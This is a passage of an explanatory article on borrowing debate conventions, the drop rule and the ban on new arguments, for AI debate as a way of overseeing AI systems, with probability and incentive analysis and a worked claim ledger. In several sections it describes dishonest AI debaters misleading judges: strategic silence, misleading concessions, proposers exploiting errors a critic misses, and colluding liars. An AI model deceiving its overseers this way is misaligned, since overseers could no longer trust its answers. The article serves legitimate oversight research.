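# Crediting unanswered claims in AI debate

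## What is a dropped argument, and what is AI debate?

AI debate is a way of supervising artificial intelligence in which AI systems argue about an answer and a judge decides which one is right. The judge may be a person or a weaker model, and the method is meant for questions the judge could not settle alone. The name comes from competitive debate, in which students argue for and against a set topic. Many competitive debaters follow two conventions that designers of AI debate might borrow. Under the drop rule, a judge treats an unanswered argument as if the other side had accepted it. The new-argument ban limits closing speeches to developing or answering arguments already in the debate.

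### How a policy debate runs

American policy debate, which some leagues call CX debate, shows both conventions clearly. An affirmative team of two proposes a plan that fits the year's topic, and a negative team of two opposes it. The first four speeches are constructives, in which each side builds its case. After each constructive, an opponent cross-examines the speaker for three minutes. Four shorter rebuttals follow, in which the teams defend their own cases and attack the other side's.

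The times below are from the August 2025 version of *Team Policy Speaking Order and Times* by NCFCA, an American league for Christian homeschoolers. The description of each speech's purpose follows *A Policy Debate* by A.C. Snider of the University of Vermont.

| Speech | Minutes | Job |
|---|---|---|
| First affirmative constructive | 8 | Set out a problem, a plan, and why the plan would solve it |
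| First negative constructive | 8 | Attack that case and raise new issues, such as disadvantages of the plan |
| Second affirmative constructive | 8 | Defend and attack; last chance for new affirmative issues |
| Second negative constructive | 8 | Defend and attack; last chance for new negative issues |
| First negative rebuttal | 5 | Carry on the attack, on different issues from the speech before |
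| First affirmative rebuttal | 5 | Answer every negative issue |
| Second negative rebuttal | 5 | Pick the winning issues and weigh them |
| Second affirmative rebuttal | 5 | The same, with the last word |

In the middle of the debate, the negative team speaks twice in a row, for thirteen minutes in total, and the affirmative then has five minutes to answer. In return, the affirmative speaks last, when the opponent can no longer reply. This is called the last-mover advantage. Without a ban on new arguments, a team could save its best material for the last speech.

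Judges and debaters take shorthand notes on a page called a flow, usually with one column per speech. They write each reply beside the argument it answers, so an unanswered argument leaves a gap in its row.

Lisa Schumacher, in *New Arguments in Rebuttals*, an article for NCFCA, imagines a negative team that raises three disadvantages of a plan in its constructives: the plan would harm the environment, unfairly favour certain stakeholders, and lengthen the wait for a vital service. If the affirmative team answers only the first two in its second constructive, the third argument is dropped. Judges who follow the *General Debate Judge Guide*, a handout for tournament judges, must then take that argument as true even if they disagree with it. The affirmative cannot answer it in its next speech, because a reply is due at the first opportunity.

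Under the same guide, a team that drops an argument loses only that argument and may still win the round. The negative has to extend the argument, which means restating it briefly in each later speech, and the judge disregards anything that the final speeches leave out. The negative also has to weigh the argument against the plan's benefits. Even if the plan would lengthen waits for a service, that may matter less than the problem it would solve.

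A team can also answer an argument but drop part of it. A coach writing for Ethos Debate, a debate-coaching site, gives the example of a standard negative argument, that the affirmative's plan falls outside the topic. The negative defines a word in the topic and gives reasons for preferring that definition. Many affirmative teams reply with a rival definition but ignore the reasons. The coach says the affirmative has then lost the round, because the negative's reasons are unanswered and it is too late to offer new ones for the rival definition. The outcome of a round can therefore depend on how finely the judge divides a speech into separate arguments.

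Applying the ban on new arguments also requires judging where one argument ends and another begins. In Schumacher's example, a fourth disadvantage (the plan would damage relations with an ally) would not be allowed in a rebuttal, because the other side could no longer ask questions about it and would have little time to respond. New evidence on the environmental harm would be allowed. A new reply can also be allowed if it comes at the first opportunity. The Ethos Debate coach points out that the first affirmative rebuttal has to say new things about the second negative constructive, because no affirmative speaker has had a turn since.

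### The conventions differ from league to league

None of this is universal, even in the United States. The written rules of OSAA, which runs school activities in Oregon, require parliamentary debate judges to disregard new arguments in rebuttals, except replies to new points from the last opposition constructive. NCFCA has no such rule. Schumacher explains that the league does not regulate when debaters may present an argument within their speaking time, and she warns competitors against suggesting that an opponent who presents one late has broken a rule. In training, the league asks judges to disregard new lines of argument in rebuttals, and it leaves the rest to their judgment. Schumacher argues that the judge of the round is best placed to tell whether a late argument is a deliberate ambush or the result of confusion, and that officials who did not watch the round could not enforce a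 rule fairly or in time.

Judges unfamiliar with the convention may resent hearing about it. The Ethos Debate coach recalls losing speaker points as a student for telling a judge that the other team had dropped a set of disadvantages and could no longer answer them.

The drop rule varies at least as much. Vancouver Debate's *Concede (or “Concession”)*, a glossary entry, defines a concession as a failure to respond and compares four formats. Public Forum, another American format, generally counts such a failure as agreement. World Schools, British Parliamentary and the Canadian national format do not always do so. (Debaters tend to use "dropped" and "conceded" interchangeably. The words are more useful apart: a conceded claim is one that the opponent has expressly accepted, and a dropped claim is one that the opponent passed over.)

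British Parliamentary debate has the most carefully worked-out alternative. Four teams compete, two on each side, and judges rank them. According to WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), which judges first compiled for the 2015 world universities championship, an unrebutted argument remains as true in the debate as it was when the speaker made it. A well-reasoned argument therefore keeps its full force. Judges cannot disregard a silly one, but it may have "little persuasive value". An unanswered argument that needs a few leaps of logic can beat a thoroughly rebutted one, but it should lose to a well-reasoned argument that rests on fewer unsupported assumptions. If a team never had the chance to reply, which happens often with four teams, the judges have to estimate how well the argument would have stood up.

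World Schools debate, the format used at the World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), penalizes late answers less. WSDC's training course for judges, *Judge Academy*, covers the case in which the opposition's first two speakers ignore a point and its third answers it. A good answer still raises the speaker's mark for content, but the delay lowers the mark for strategy, which carries half as much weight.

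In all these formats, the judge stays out of the argument. WSDC gives the example of a team that claims the United Kingdom produced a million electric cars last year, which the other team doesn't challenge. Even a judge who works in the field and knows that the figure was 39,000 must not use that knowledge. WUDC lets judges reject claims that contradict common knowledge or are wildly implausible, but a claim about a production figure doesn't meet either condition. Staying out is reasonable in a contest between students, many of whom did not choose their side, because the judge is there to decide who argued better, but it would be very frustrating for someone who needs to know how many cars the country made.

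### The 2018 proposal

That someone is the overseer of an AI system. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI, starts from a problem in training. Developers can train a system on human judgments of its answers as long as people can tell good answers from bad ones, but those judgments become unreliable once the answers are too complicated. A second system could point out flaws, but a person may not be able to tell whether an alleged flaw is real, so somebody has to be able to answer the criticism, then somebody has to be able to respond to that answer, and so on.

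In AI debate, two AI debaters see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and then a human judge decides who gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. In debate training, the verdict is the reward. The debaters play many games, typically against copies of themselves, and learn to do whatever wins. Because human judges are slow and expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the games. After training, developers can skip the debate and use the answers directly.

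AI debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an open empirical question. If the claim holds, the best way to win is to be honest and convincing.

Unlike students, these debaters choose what to argue for, and may choose the same answer. When only one answer is being debated, the debater who gives and defends it is the proposer and the one who argues against it is the critic. In the paper's example, Alice and Bob debate where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They respond to each other's last point rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. A debater who abandons the line of argument ("Wait,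 no... Hawaii!") should lose.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The theoretical case for such short debates comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by how much work it takes to solve them or to check a solution. Here a judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its work grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Theorists use this as a stand-in for "feasible". Four classes of problem matter, each containing the one before:

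- NP: problems where a "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check, as with a completed sudoku.
- MA: the same, except that the judge may toss coins while checking and accept a small chance of error.
- PSPACE: problems that a computer can solve with a feasible amount of memory, however long it takes.
- NEXP: problems where the proof of a "yes" may be exponentially long, too long for the judge even to read.

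With a single AI adviser, the judge can handle NP. Write H(q, x) = 1 if the judge accepts statement x as settling question q in favour of "yes". The adviser succeeds if there is some x that makes H(q, x) = 1. Add a critic who replies with y, and the proposer needs an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y. In other words the opening statement has to survive the best reply. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every", and Irving and colleagues show that with polynomially many turns and perfect play the judge can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. (A judge who tosses coins can get as far as NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot consult each other, but that is a different game.)

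Their example of counting primes shows why debate is powerful. There are 78,498 primes below one million. Suppose the proposer claims there are 78,500. The critic asks how many lie below half a million and how many above, and the proposer has to answer. The two numbers must add up to 78,500, so at least one of them is wrong. The critic picks a wrong one, the proposer splits that range in two, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, so the judge only has to check some addition and test that number.

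The proposer's figure for the half that the critic did not pick may also be wrong. The proposer might have claimed 41,539 primes in the lower half and 36,961 in the upper, both too high by one. Exposing one error is enough for the judge to reject the total, so leaving the other unchallenged does no harm. It would do harm if the judge then recorded the unchallenged figure as established.

Irving and colleagues note that their game differs from competitive debate in how it should treat unanswered arguments. Student debaters are penalized for failing to answer all of the other side's arguments, but in AI debate refuting one should be enough. Otherwise a critic could not concentrate on the decisive flaw, and debates would have to get longer to cover everything. They add that human judges may find this unintuitive and need explicit instructions. Applying the drop rule to AI debate therefore requires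 a way to handle a critic who leaves nine claims unanswered because refuting the tenth is enough to win.

The theory also assumes a judge who makes no mistakes and debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) relaxes the assumption about computing power. In its version of the game, one player's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts, and the other's is one minus that. For problems with a suitable protocol, a debater arguing for the correct answer has a strategy that runs within a fixed time budget and earns the larger expected payoff whatever the opponent does.

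Language models could not hold a serious debate in 2018, so the first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole image, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false one, and took turns revealing single pixels to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was a small neural network that could identify the digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of games if the liar had to name a false digit in advance, but only 74.4% if the liar could adapt its choice during the game. In the second version, the honest side won 81.5% of games when it moved second and 67.4% when it moved first. The benefits of making the liar commit early and of moving last both fit the reasoning behind the new-argument ban. However, revealing a pixel is very different from making an argument, since the debaters could not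 lie about a pixel's value but nobody can guarantee that a sentence is true.

### What the drop rule offers an overseer

The same paper describes a second picture game, played informally, that uses something very like the drop rule. Two human debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it in words before a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, he can reveal it and win. So if he doesn't reveal it, the judge may take that as an admission that she is telling the truth. Most of Alice's claims never need to be checked because Bob could check any one of them.

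The judge is also spared most of the checking in their example of a proof that runs to thousands of pages, in mathematics the judge has never studied. The critic says that the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The proposer defends the lemma, and the two narrow the dispute to one small inference. Both accept three statements about objects called free functors, but the critic denies that a fourth follows. A judge with no idea what a free functor is can still see that it does follow, and rules for the proposer. The judge doesn't have to verify the three statements, or the 1,728 pages before the lemma, which the critic in effect accepted by calling the lemma the first mistake.

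In that example, the debaters explicitly agree on the three statements. The drop rule would also treat claims as agreed when the critic merely leaves them unanswered, which could save the judge a lot of time. Suppose an answer rests on four hundred claims and the judge has an hour. The judge would have nine seconds to check each one. If the critic contests only six and the judge accepts the rest, the judge has ten minutes for each of the six. A claim ledger, the AI counterpart of the debater's flow, would list each claim with its replies and current status, so the judge could find those six without rereading everything. In debate training, this would save time in every game that a person judges. But the saving is worthwhile only if the critic's silence on the other 394 claims is some evidence that they are true.

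## Why should an unanswered claim be believed?

A judge might accept those 394 claims for either of two reasons. On the procedural reading of the drop rule, the judge counts them as settled for this debate, true or not, because the critic had a chance to contest them and didn't. On the evidential reading, the critic's silence makes them more likely to be true. The procedural reading is enough for a student tournament, but not for an overseer who means to act on the answer, because a claim about how many electric cars a country made can be false even if the critic never contests it.

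### Silence as procedure

American civil courts use the procedural reading at the start of a lawsuit. The plaintiff files a complaint in numbered paragraphs, and the defendant usually has 21 days to answer it. Under Rule 8(b)(6) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title III. Pleadings and Motions (Rules 7-16)*, a defendant who has to answer an allegation and doesn't deny it has admitted it, unless the allegation is about the amount of damages. Later in a case, one side can also send the other a list of statements to admit or deny. The American Bar Association's *Burden on Responding Party* quotes a federal court in New York as saying that an admission at that stage, unless withdrawn, "goes beyond being mere evidence" and removes the need to prove the point at trial, so other evidence can't outweigh it.

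The court rules also contain safeguards that the debating convention lacks. A defendant who doesn't know enough to form a belief about an allegation can say so, which counts as a denial. A defendant can also admit part of an allegation and deny the rest, or ask for a clearer complaint if the original is too vague to answer. Silence counts as an admission only where the rules require an answer; otherwise, the court treats the allegation as denied. Silence also doesn't cure some defects. For example, a court that discovers it has no jurisdiction over the subject of a case must dismiss it, even if nobody has objected. A critic in AI debate who can only contest a claim or pass over it cannot plead ignorance, so the judge can't tell whether the critic checked an unanswered claim or had no idea if it was true.

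Courts and AI debate also differ in whom a mistake harms. The U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* are meant to secure the "just, speedy, and inexpensive" resolution of cases. It seems fair enough to resolve a case faster at the risk of wronging a defendant who had notice, time to reply and its own money at stake. When a critic in AI debate overlooks a false claim, the mistake harms the overseer, who was relying on the critic to object.

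The procedural reading also has a mathematical form. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments in a dispute survive, using only information about which arguments attack which. A framework is a set of arguments and a list of pairs (a, b), each meaning that a attacks b. A set of arguments defends a if every attacker of a is attacked by some member of the set. The arguments that even a cautious reasoner should accept form what Dung called the grounded extension. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and grows by repeatedly adding whatever the current set defends, until there is nothing left to add.

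In the vacation debate between Alice and Bob, Alice's point about the passport attacks the proposal to visit Bali, and Bob's point about expedited passports attacks Alice's. Nothing attacks Bob's point, so the procedure accepts it. Bob's point defeats Alice's, so the procedure also accepts the proposal to visit Bali. The result is the same whether or not an expedited passport really takes two weeks, because the procedure ignores what the arguments mean. It is meant only to work out what follows from a pattern of attacks, not whether anyone would have attacked a false statement.

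Crediting unanswered claims also favours whoever speaks last, since nobody can reply to the final argument. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, abramdemski (2020) considered a similar rule, under which unrefuted statements stand unless they are patently false, and refutations are decisive unless they are refuted in turn. He rejected it because it rewards having the last word.

### When a failure to object is evidence

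"Nobody has refuted it, so it is true" is a textbook fallacy called the argument from ignorance. Bertrand Russell's example was a teapot orbiting the sun. Nobody can show that it isn't there, but that is no reason to believe in it, since nobody could have spotted its absence. Yet some arguments of much the same form are good. If an airport's departure board shows no flight to Oslo this afternoon, there probably isn't one.

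The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Arguments from Ignorance*, contends that the argument from ignorance is a common and legitimate kind of reasoning, though it is traditionally classed as a fallacy. Wagemans's *Conceptualizing Fallacies* contrasts Walton's view with that of Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who hold that such arguments are always fallacious. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, treat the argument as a matter of probability. They argue that the textbook examples have the same structure as ordinary inductive arguments but are weak.

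What makes the departure board a strong case is a condition that *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* calls the epistemic closure principle: if the claim were true, people would know it was true. The airport lists all its flights, so a missing one means something. (The paper's own thesis is that some arguments from ignorance are good even where the principle need not hold.)

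In AI debate, the corresponding condition is that if the claim were false, the critic would find out and object.

The critic may fail to notice that a claim is false because it is too weak, or because it makes the same mistakes as the proposer. Shared mistakes are a particular worry when the two debaters are copies of one model, as they typically are in debate training. A critic may also know that an argument contains an error but be unable to locate it, which is the problem of obfuscated arguments.

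A critic who has found a flaw may still use its turn for something more useful, as in the prime-counting debate, where exposing one of the two errors was enough to win. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that debaters have a tree of questions and sub-questions in their heads, and that following one path through it lets the judge verify properties of the whole tree. That works if the critic picks the path most likely to expose an error.

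The judge should therefore wait to see whether the attack succeeds before drawing conclusions about the claims the critic didn't attack. If the critic attacks the claim it considers weakest and that claim holds up, that is a good sign for the others. If the attack succeeds, the judge learns almost nothing about the others, because the critic had no need to mention them whether or not they were true. This partly answers the worry about a critic who ignores nine claims because refuting the tenth is enough, since the judge can rule for the critic without treating the nine as established.

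### How much a silence is worth

Probability theory gives the size of the update. Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, and silence changes them as follows:

odds after silence = odds before × P(silence if true) / P(silence if false)

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, so its odds are 1 to 1, and the critic stays silent on 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones. It objects to the other 40% of true claims because it is mistaken or hopes to fool the judge. The ratio is 0.6/0.1 = 6, so the critic's silence raises the odds to 6 to 1 and the probability to 6/7, or 0.86. If the critic instead stays silent on half of the false claims, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and the probability rises only to 0.55.

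Most answers depend on more than one claim. If ten independent claims each have a 6/7 probability of being true, the probability that all are true is (6/7)^10, or 0.21. The table repeats the calculation for better and worse critics, assuming even prior odds and that every critic leaves 60% of true claims unanswered.

| Share of false claims the critic misses | Likelihood ratio | Probability that one unanswered claim is true | Probability that ten are all true |
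|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 6 | 0.86 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.55 | 0.002 |
| 60% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

A judge who followed the drop rule literally would put 1 in every cell of the last two columns. With the critic who misses 10%, that judge would be certain of an argument that has a flaw about four times in five. The drop rule corresponds to an infinite ratio, while the world universities' convention, which leaves an unrebutted argument exactly as true as when the speaker made it, corresponds to a ratio of 1. Neither ratio is likely to be right for any real critic.

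For 394 unanswered claims all to be true with probability 0.9, each would need odds of about 3,700 to 1. Silence could hardly raise a claim that far from even odds. But if 99 in 100 of the proposer's claims are true to begin with, silence need only be about 38 times as likely after a true claim as after a false one. A critic who stays silent on 60% of true claims could reach that ratio by staying silent on no more than about one false claim in sixty. So the drop rule is safest with a proposer that is already reliable. It does little for a claim that was implausible from the start. If a claim has a 1% chance of being true, a silence with a ratio of 6 raises that chance to only 6%.

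These calculations assume the claims are independent, which they usually won't be. If one misunderstanding could affect several claims, they tend to be true together or false together, and the chance that all ten are true is between 0.21 and 0.86. This makes the whole argument more likely to be correct, but a critic that shares the misunderstanding will miss every error.

The share of false claims that a critic misses also depends on who chooses the claims. A critic might catch 90% of the mistakes a proposer makes by accident. But a proposer that has learned from thousands of debates which errors the critic misses will make more of them, so the lack of an answer will be weaker evidence for its claims than for those of a proposer that only makes honest mistakes.

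A critic may stay silent on a false claim because it missed the error or because it found the error and didn't object. If it finds a fraction f of false claims and objects to a fraction m of those it finds, it stays silent on 1 − fm of all false claims. A critic that finds 95% and objects to 95% of those stays silent on about 10%. One that finds every false claim but objects to only half stays silent on 50%, so its silence is no better evidence for the judge than that of a critic that finds only half and objects to all of those. Making critics more capable raises f, but raising m depends on what the rules reward.

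### What OpenAI's judges were told to assume

A team at OpenAI that ran debates between people in 2019 made the most explicit attempt to tell judges what silence means. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the rules the team had reached. The questions were short but tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when an ice cube with an air bubble in it melts. One debater argued honestly for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate.

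In each round, each debater supports their position with two to four claims totaling at most 250 characters. Each then raises objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. The other debater either challenges an objection or concedes it, and a conceded objection becomes part of the conceding debater's own argument. If any objections are challenged, one becomes the subject of the next round. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate.

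Their worked example is another count of primes. It starts with the numbers up to 20 and narrows to whether there are one or two primes from 6 to 10.

The debate stops when it reaches a limit on the number of rounds or when no challenged objection remains. If it stops with rounds to spare, the team told judges to make two assumptions:

- For a conceded objection: if the debaters had argued about it, the judge would more likely than not have accepted it.
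- For everything else: there is no obvious objection to any other claim that the judge would probably have accepted.

The second of these is a drop rule, but it covers only obvious objections and applies only if the debaters still had rounds left to argue about them.

Judges also had to assume that exactly one debater was honest and as helpful as possible. They could then vote against any debater they caught lying, and accept anything both debaters agreed on, since one of them had to be honest. Barnes and colleagues considered this easier than weighing the overall strength of two cases.

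They knew that the assumption might be false in a real system, where both debaters might lie. They defended it by appealing to incentives. If a judge who makes this assumption prefers honesty to every dishonest strategy more than half the time, honesty is the best way to play. How the judge treats two liars doesn't affect that conclusion, because two liars are not playing optimally. But the argument applies to debaters that have finished learning. Early in training, they may both be dishonest much of the time, and the judge would accept a false claim they agree on. Barnes and colleagues had a related concern, that a judge who rewards only complete honesty gives a debater no credit for becoming slightly less dishonest, so it may never learn to be honest.

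Even with an honest critic, silence is weaker support for a claim than express agreement, because the critic may have run out of characters before responding to it.

### Why the assumptions were probably wrong

Barnes and colleagues wrote that they were "pretty sure" the two assumptions did not describe how a judge should update. What a judge should infer from an objection, a concession or a silence depends on when debaters choose to object and concede, and debaters make those choices by predicting what the judge will infer.

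Their example is a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning. Because the next round decides the whole debate, this debater gains from making any objection with more than a 10% chance of success. If it raises a side issue on which it has a 15% chance, the honest debater can challenge the objection and win 85% of the time. But if conceding would leave the honest debater with an 88% chance of winning, it should concede. The judge, as instructed, then assumes that the objection would probably have succeeded, when it had an 85% chance of failing.

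The assumption that a debater stays silent only when it has no good objection fails for the same reason. Suppose the honest debater has a 90% chance of winning and notices a false claim, to which it has an objection that the judge would accept 85% of the time. Objecting would stake the whole debate on that point and lower its chance of winning to 85%, so it says nothing. The judge then wrongly concludes that it had no such objection, though silence from a debater so far ahead can be nearly worthless as evidence. Silence from the losing debater would be much stronger evidence, because with a 10% chance of winning, it should raise any objection more likely than that to succeed.

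There is also no single correct way for a judge to interpret a concession. Suppose judges treat a concession as so damaging that a debater who makes one has only a 30% chance of winning. Debaters will then concede an objection only if it has more than a 70% chance of success, so the judges are right to take concessions seriously. If judges instead give concessions so little weight that a debater who makes one still wins 88% of the time, debaters will concede any objection with more than a 12% chance of success, and the judges are right to give concessions little weight. Both conventions are self-consistent, but a likelihood ratio measured under one would mislead a judge who used it under the other. Developers would have to measure the ratio with critics trained under the instructions that the judge will follow.

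Paul Christiano, a member of the team, proposed a more general instruction when abramdemski raised the question of judging in July 2020. If nobody challenges a statement and there is time for N more turns after a challenge, the judge should assume that the debater could have defended the statement in a debate of N turns. If no time is left, the judge should infer nothing from the silence and make a best guess. Christiano accepted that the assumption would be false early in training. Even at the end of training, he wrote, the judge would know only that neither debater expected to win such a debate by a significant margin. He called how much to infer from that "basically the open research question".

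In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy suggested dropping special assumptions and having judges give their honest opinion. A judge who did so would give silence whatever weight it deserved as evidence. But abramdemski worried that an honest judge would give a poor training signal. For instance, if one debater answers first, that debater can usually take the best answer, and a judge who knows this may be very lenient toward it.

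A procedural rule that penalizes silence can also make silence better evidence, because it gives a critic who has found a flaw more reason to mention it. But it may also make critics object to everything, just in case. Suppose the penalty cuts silence on false claims from 50% to 10% and on true claims from 60% to 20%. The likelihood ratio for silence rises from 1.2 to 2, so an unanswered claim that started at even odds now has a 0.67 probability of being true, but the judge has twice as many disputed true claims to look into.

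### Why conceding has to pay

A debater rewarded only for winning has little reason to concede anything important. Suppose the critic gets 1 for winning a dispute over a claim and 0 for either losing it or conceding. The critic then does better to contest the claim even with a 3% chance of persuading the judge. It should therefore contest nearly every claim, true or false, and the judge again has to check all four hundred.

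If conceding earns 0.2, the critic should concede whenever its chance of winning is below 20%, so the judge can infer from a concession that the chance was roughly that low. If conceding earned 0.8, the critic would also give up objections with a 70% chance of success. The reward must therefore be worth more than a hopeless objection and less than a good one.

Even when the reward for conceding is set correctly, a concession shows what the critic expects the judge to accept, which isn't always what the critic believes. If the flaw is real but the judge would never follow the explanation, the critic does best to concede and take the 0.2 reward.

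OpenAI's team later changed the incentives in several ways. Under the 2020 rules, the last dispute decided the whole debate, and an untenable claim made earlier carried no penalty of its own. Christiano told abramdemski that a newer version returned the debaters to the original question after the dispute. A debater could then concede, but would eventually be penalized for any untenable claim they had made.

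*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes a penalty for continuing a debate. After each round, the debaters state whether they would give up a small part of their score to pursue one of the disputed points. If only one would, that debater chooses the point; if both would, one of them is selected at random to choose; if neither would, the debate ends. The penalty was meant to stop dishonest debaters from asking the same question forever, but it also rewards debaters for letting a point go. With a penalty equivalent to five percentage points, the debater who had a 10% chance of winning would need an objection with more than a 15% chance. When both decline to continue, the judge learns that neither expected to gain more than the penalty. A smaller penalty makes their silence more informative but makes debates longer.

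Barnes and Christiano also stopped scoring debates as wins and losses, to reward debaters for admitting uncertainty. In their example, an honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true, which is correct, and a dishonest one gives it 99.99%. If the judge picks whoever was closer, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. They switched to a proper scoring rule, a formula under which debaters maximize their expected score by reporting their true beliefs. With a logarithmic rule, the honest debater falls behind by 0.02 points when the claim is true and gains 5.3 when it is false, for an average lead of about 0.09. A critic scored this way doesn't have to either contest a claim or pass over it. It can give the claim 98%, or 50% if it has no idea, much as a defendant can tell a court that it doesn't know whether an allegation is true.

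## How would the drop rule be written for an AI judge?

A judge has to identify which claims the critic left unanswered before deciding how much the silence counts. A tournament judge does this by looking for gaps in the rows of a flow, but a language model needs written instructions for building a claim ledger. Several choices in those instructions can change the verdict.

Suppose the question is whether a database migration can run without downtime. A migration changes the structure of a database, and some changes make an application unavailable until they finish. The debate has three turns:

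1. The proposer says yes, because the migration adds one column with a constant default, PostgreSQL (the database software) adds such a column without rewriting the table, and the rollback script was tested.
2. The critic objects that the team tested the rollback script, which would undo the change, only on an empty table.
3. The proposer replies that the script is only three lines long.

### Building the ledger

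The ledger keeper starts by splitting each turn into numbered claims. The proposer's opening contains three: C1 (one column with a constant default), C2 (no rewriting) and C3 (a tested rollback script). A coarser ledger might have a single entry, "the migration is quick and reversible". The critic's objection would then count as a reply to the whole case, so the critic would have dropped nothing. A finer ledger would split C1 in two and record an extra drop. A reasonable unit is a statement the judge could settle with one check, so C1 can stay whole because one look at the migration file would settle both halves.

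The ledger should also keep the debaters' own words. If C2 became "PostgreSQL adds columns quickly", the judge would treat the critic's silence as conceding a broader claim than the proposer made. *ActReview* (2026), a paper on automated peer review, takes a similar approach. It prompts a model to split a review into separate weaknesses, merging closely related points and preserving the reviewer's wording whenever possible.

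Matching replies to claims requires deciding what counts as an answer. "The proposer is being wildly optimistic" applies to every claim without answering any. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) scores rebuttals from 1 to 10 on whether they address a specific argument, locate the error, explain why it is wrong and show its effect. That scale is good for measuring the strength of a reply, but too demanding as a test of whether a claim was answered at all. If a weak reply counted as silence, the ledger keeper would be settling disputes before the judge saw them. A reply should count if it identifies a claim, by name or by content, and gives a reason to doubt it. The critic's point about the empty table passes this test, and so does the proposer's weak point about the three lines.

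Some responses are neither answers nor silence. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), an entry in a competition to classify answers from American presidential interviews, describes a scheme for these from researchers who study evasive politicians. Under this scheme, an explicit answer is a clear reply. Implicit, general, partial, dodging and deflecting answers are ambivalent. Declining to answer, claiming ignorance and asking for clarification are clear non-replies.

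A debate ledger would have to treat some of these differently. A critic who says it can't tell whether PostgreSQL rewrites the table has not answered C2, but has given the judge no reason to believe C2. A critic who asks what C2 means should get more time. If a critic answers half of a claim, the ledger keeper can divide the claim and mark the unanswered half as dropped. The competition similarly splits multi-part questions before anyone labels the answers.

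A reply is due in the opponent's first turn after the claim, so replies to C1, C2 and C3 were all due in turn 2. If an answer to C2 came after that, the new-argument ban would determine whether the judge could still consider it. Claims made in the final turn need a separate mark because the opponent had no chance to answer them.

| Entry | Turn | Claim | Reply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | The migration adds one column with a constant default | None | Dropped |
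| C2 | 1 | PostgreSQL adds such a column without rewriting the table | None | Dropped |
| C3 | 1 | The rollback script was tested | O1 | Answered |
| O1 | 2 | The team tested it only on an empty table | R1 | Answered |
| R1 | 3 | The script is only three lines long | None possible | No reply due |

If the critic had written "the migration does add just one column with a constant default", C1 would be conceded instead of dropped.

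The judge then has to decide how likely each dropped claim is to be true and how much it matters. The critic's silence is evidence only about the likelihood, since a critic may ignore a claim that is true but irrelevant. If silence also made a claim count as more important, a proposer could win by padding its case with trivia. So the judge should assess importance separately, by asking what would follow if the claim were false. If C2 is false, PostgreSQL may have to rewrite a huge table while users wait. If C3 is false, the migration still runs without downtime unless something goes wrong. The critic also hasn't granted that the three claims together are enough to establish the proposer's conclusion, because the proposer never stated that step.

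### Three verdicts from one ledger

Suppose the judge gives C1 a 0.9 probability of being true and C2 a 0.7 probability before considering the critic's silence. It gives C3 a 0.4 probability after reading the exchange about the rollback script. As in the earlier calculation, the critic stays silent on 60% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so its silence multiplies a claim's odds of being true by 6. C2's odds rise from 7:3 to 14:1, a probability of 0.93.

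The last two columns of the table give the probability that the proposer's case holds up, treating the claims as independent. In one column the case needs only C1 and C2, and in the other it needs all three claims.

| Rule | C1 | C2 | C3 | Case needs C1 and C2 | Case needs all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: dropped claims are true | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Weighted: silence multiplies the odds by 6 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
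| No rule: silence changes nothing | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

If the judge only has to name a winner, all three rules give the same result: the critic wins if the rollback script is essential, and the proposer wins otherwise. The verdict depends on how important C3 is, which no drop rule can determine.

The choice of rule affects how much the overseer still has to check. Suppose the rollback script is inessential, and the overseer will run the migration only if the case has at least a 0.95 probability of holding up. Under the strict rule, the overseer runs it without further checks. Under the weighted rule, the probability is only 0.92, so the overseer looks up C2 in the PostgreSQL documentation. C2 is true of version 11 and later, and if the database runs one of those versions, the probability rises to 0.98. With no rule, confirming C2 raises the probability only to 0.90, so the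 overseer also has to open the migration file and check C1. The weighted rule therefore saves one of the two checks. The strict rule saves both, but it would also skip them if the database were running version 10, where C2 is false.

The multiplier of 6 shouldn't be the same in both columns. If C3 is essential and the critic has refuted it, the critic's silence on C1 and C2 counts for almost nothing. If C3 is inessential, the critic used its only objection on a claim that could not decide the debate. It may have had nothing to say against C1 and C2, in which case its silence counts for more than usual, or it may have misjudged which claims mattered.

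### Leaving the bookkeeping to the debaters

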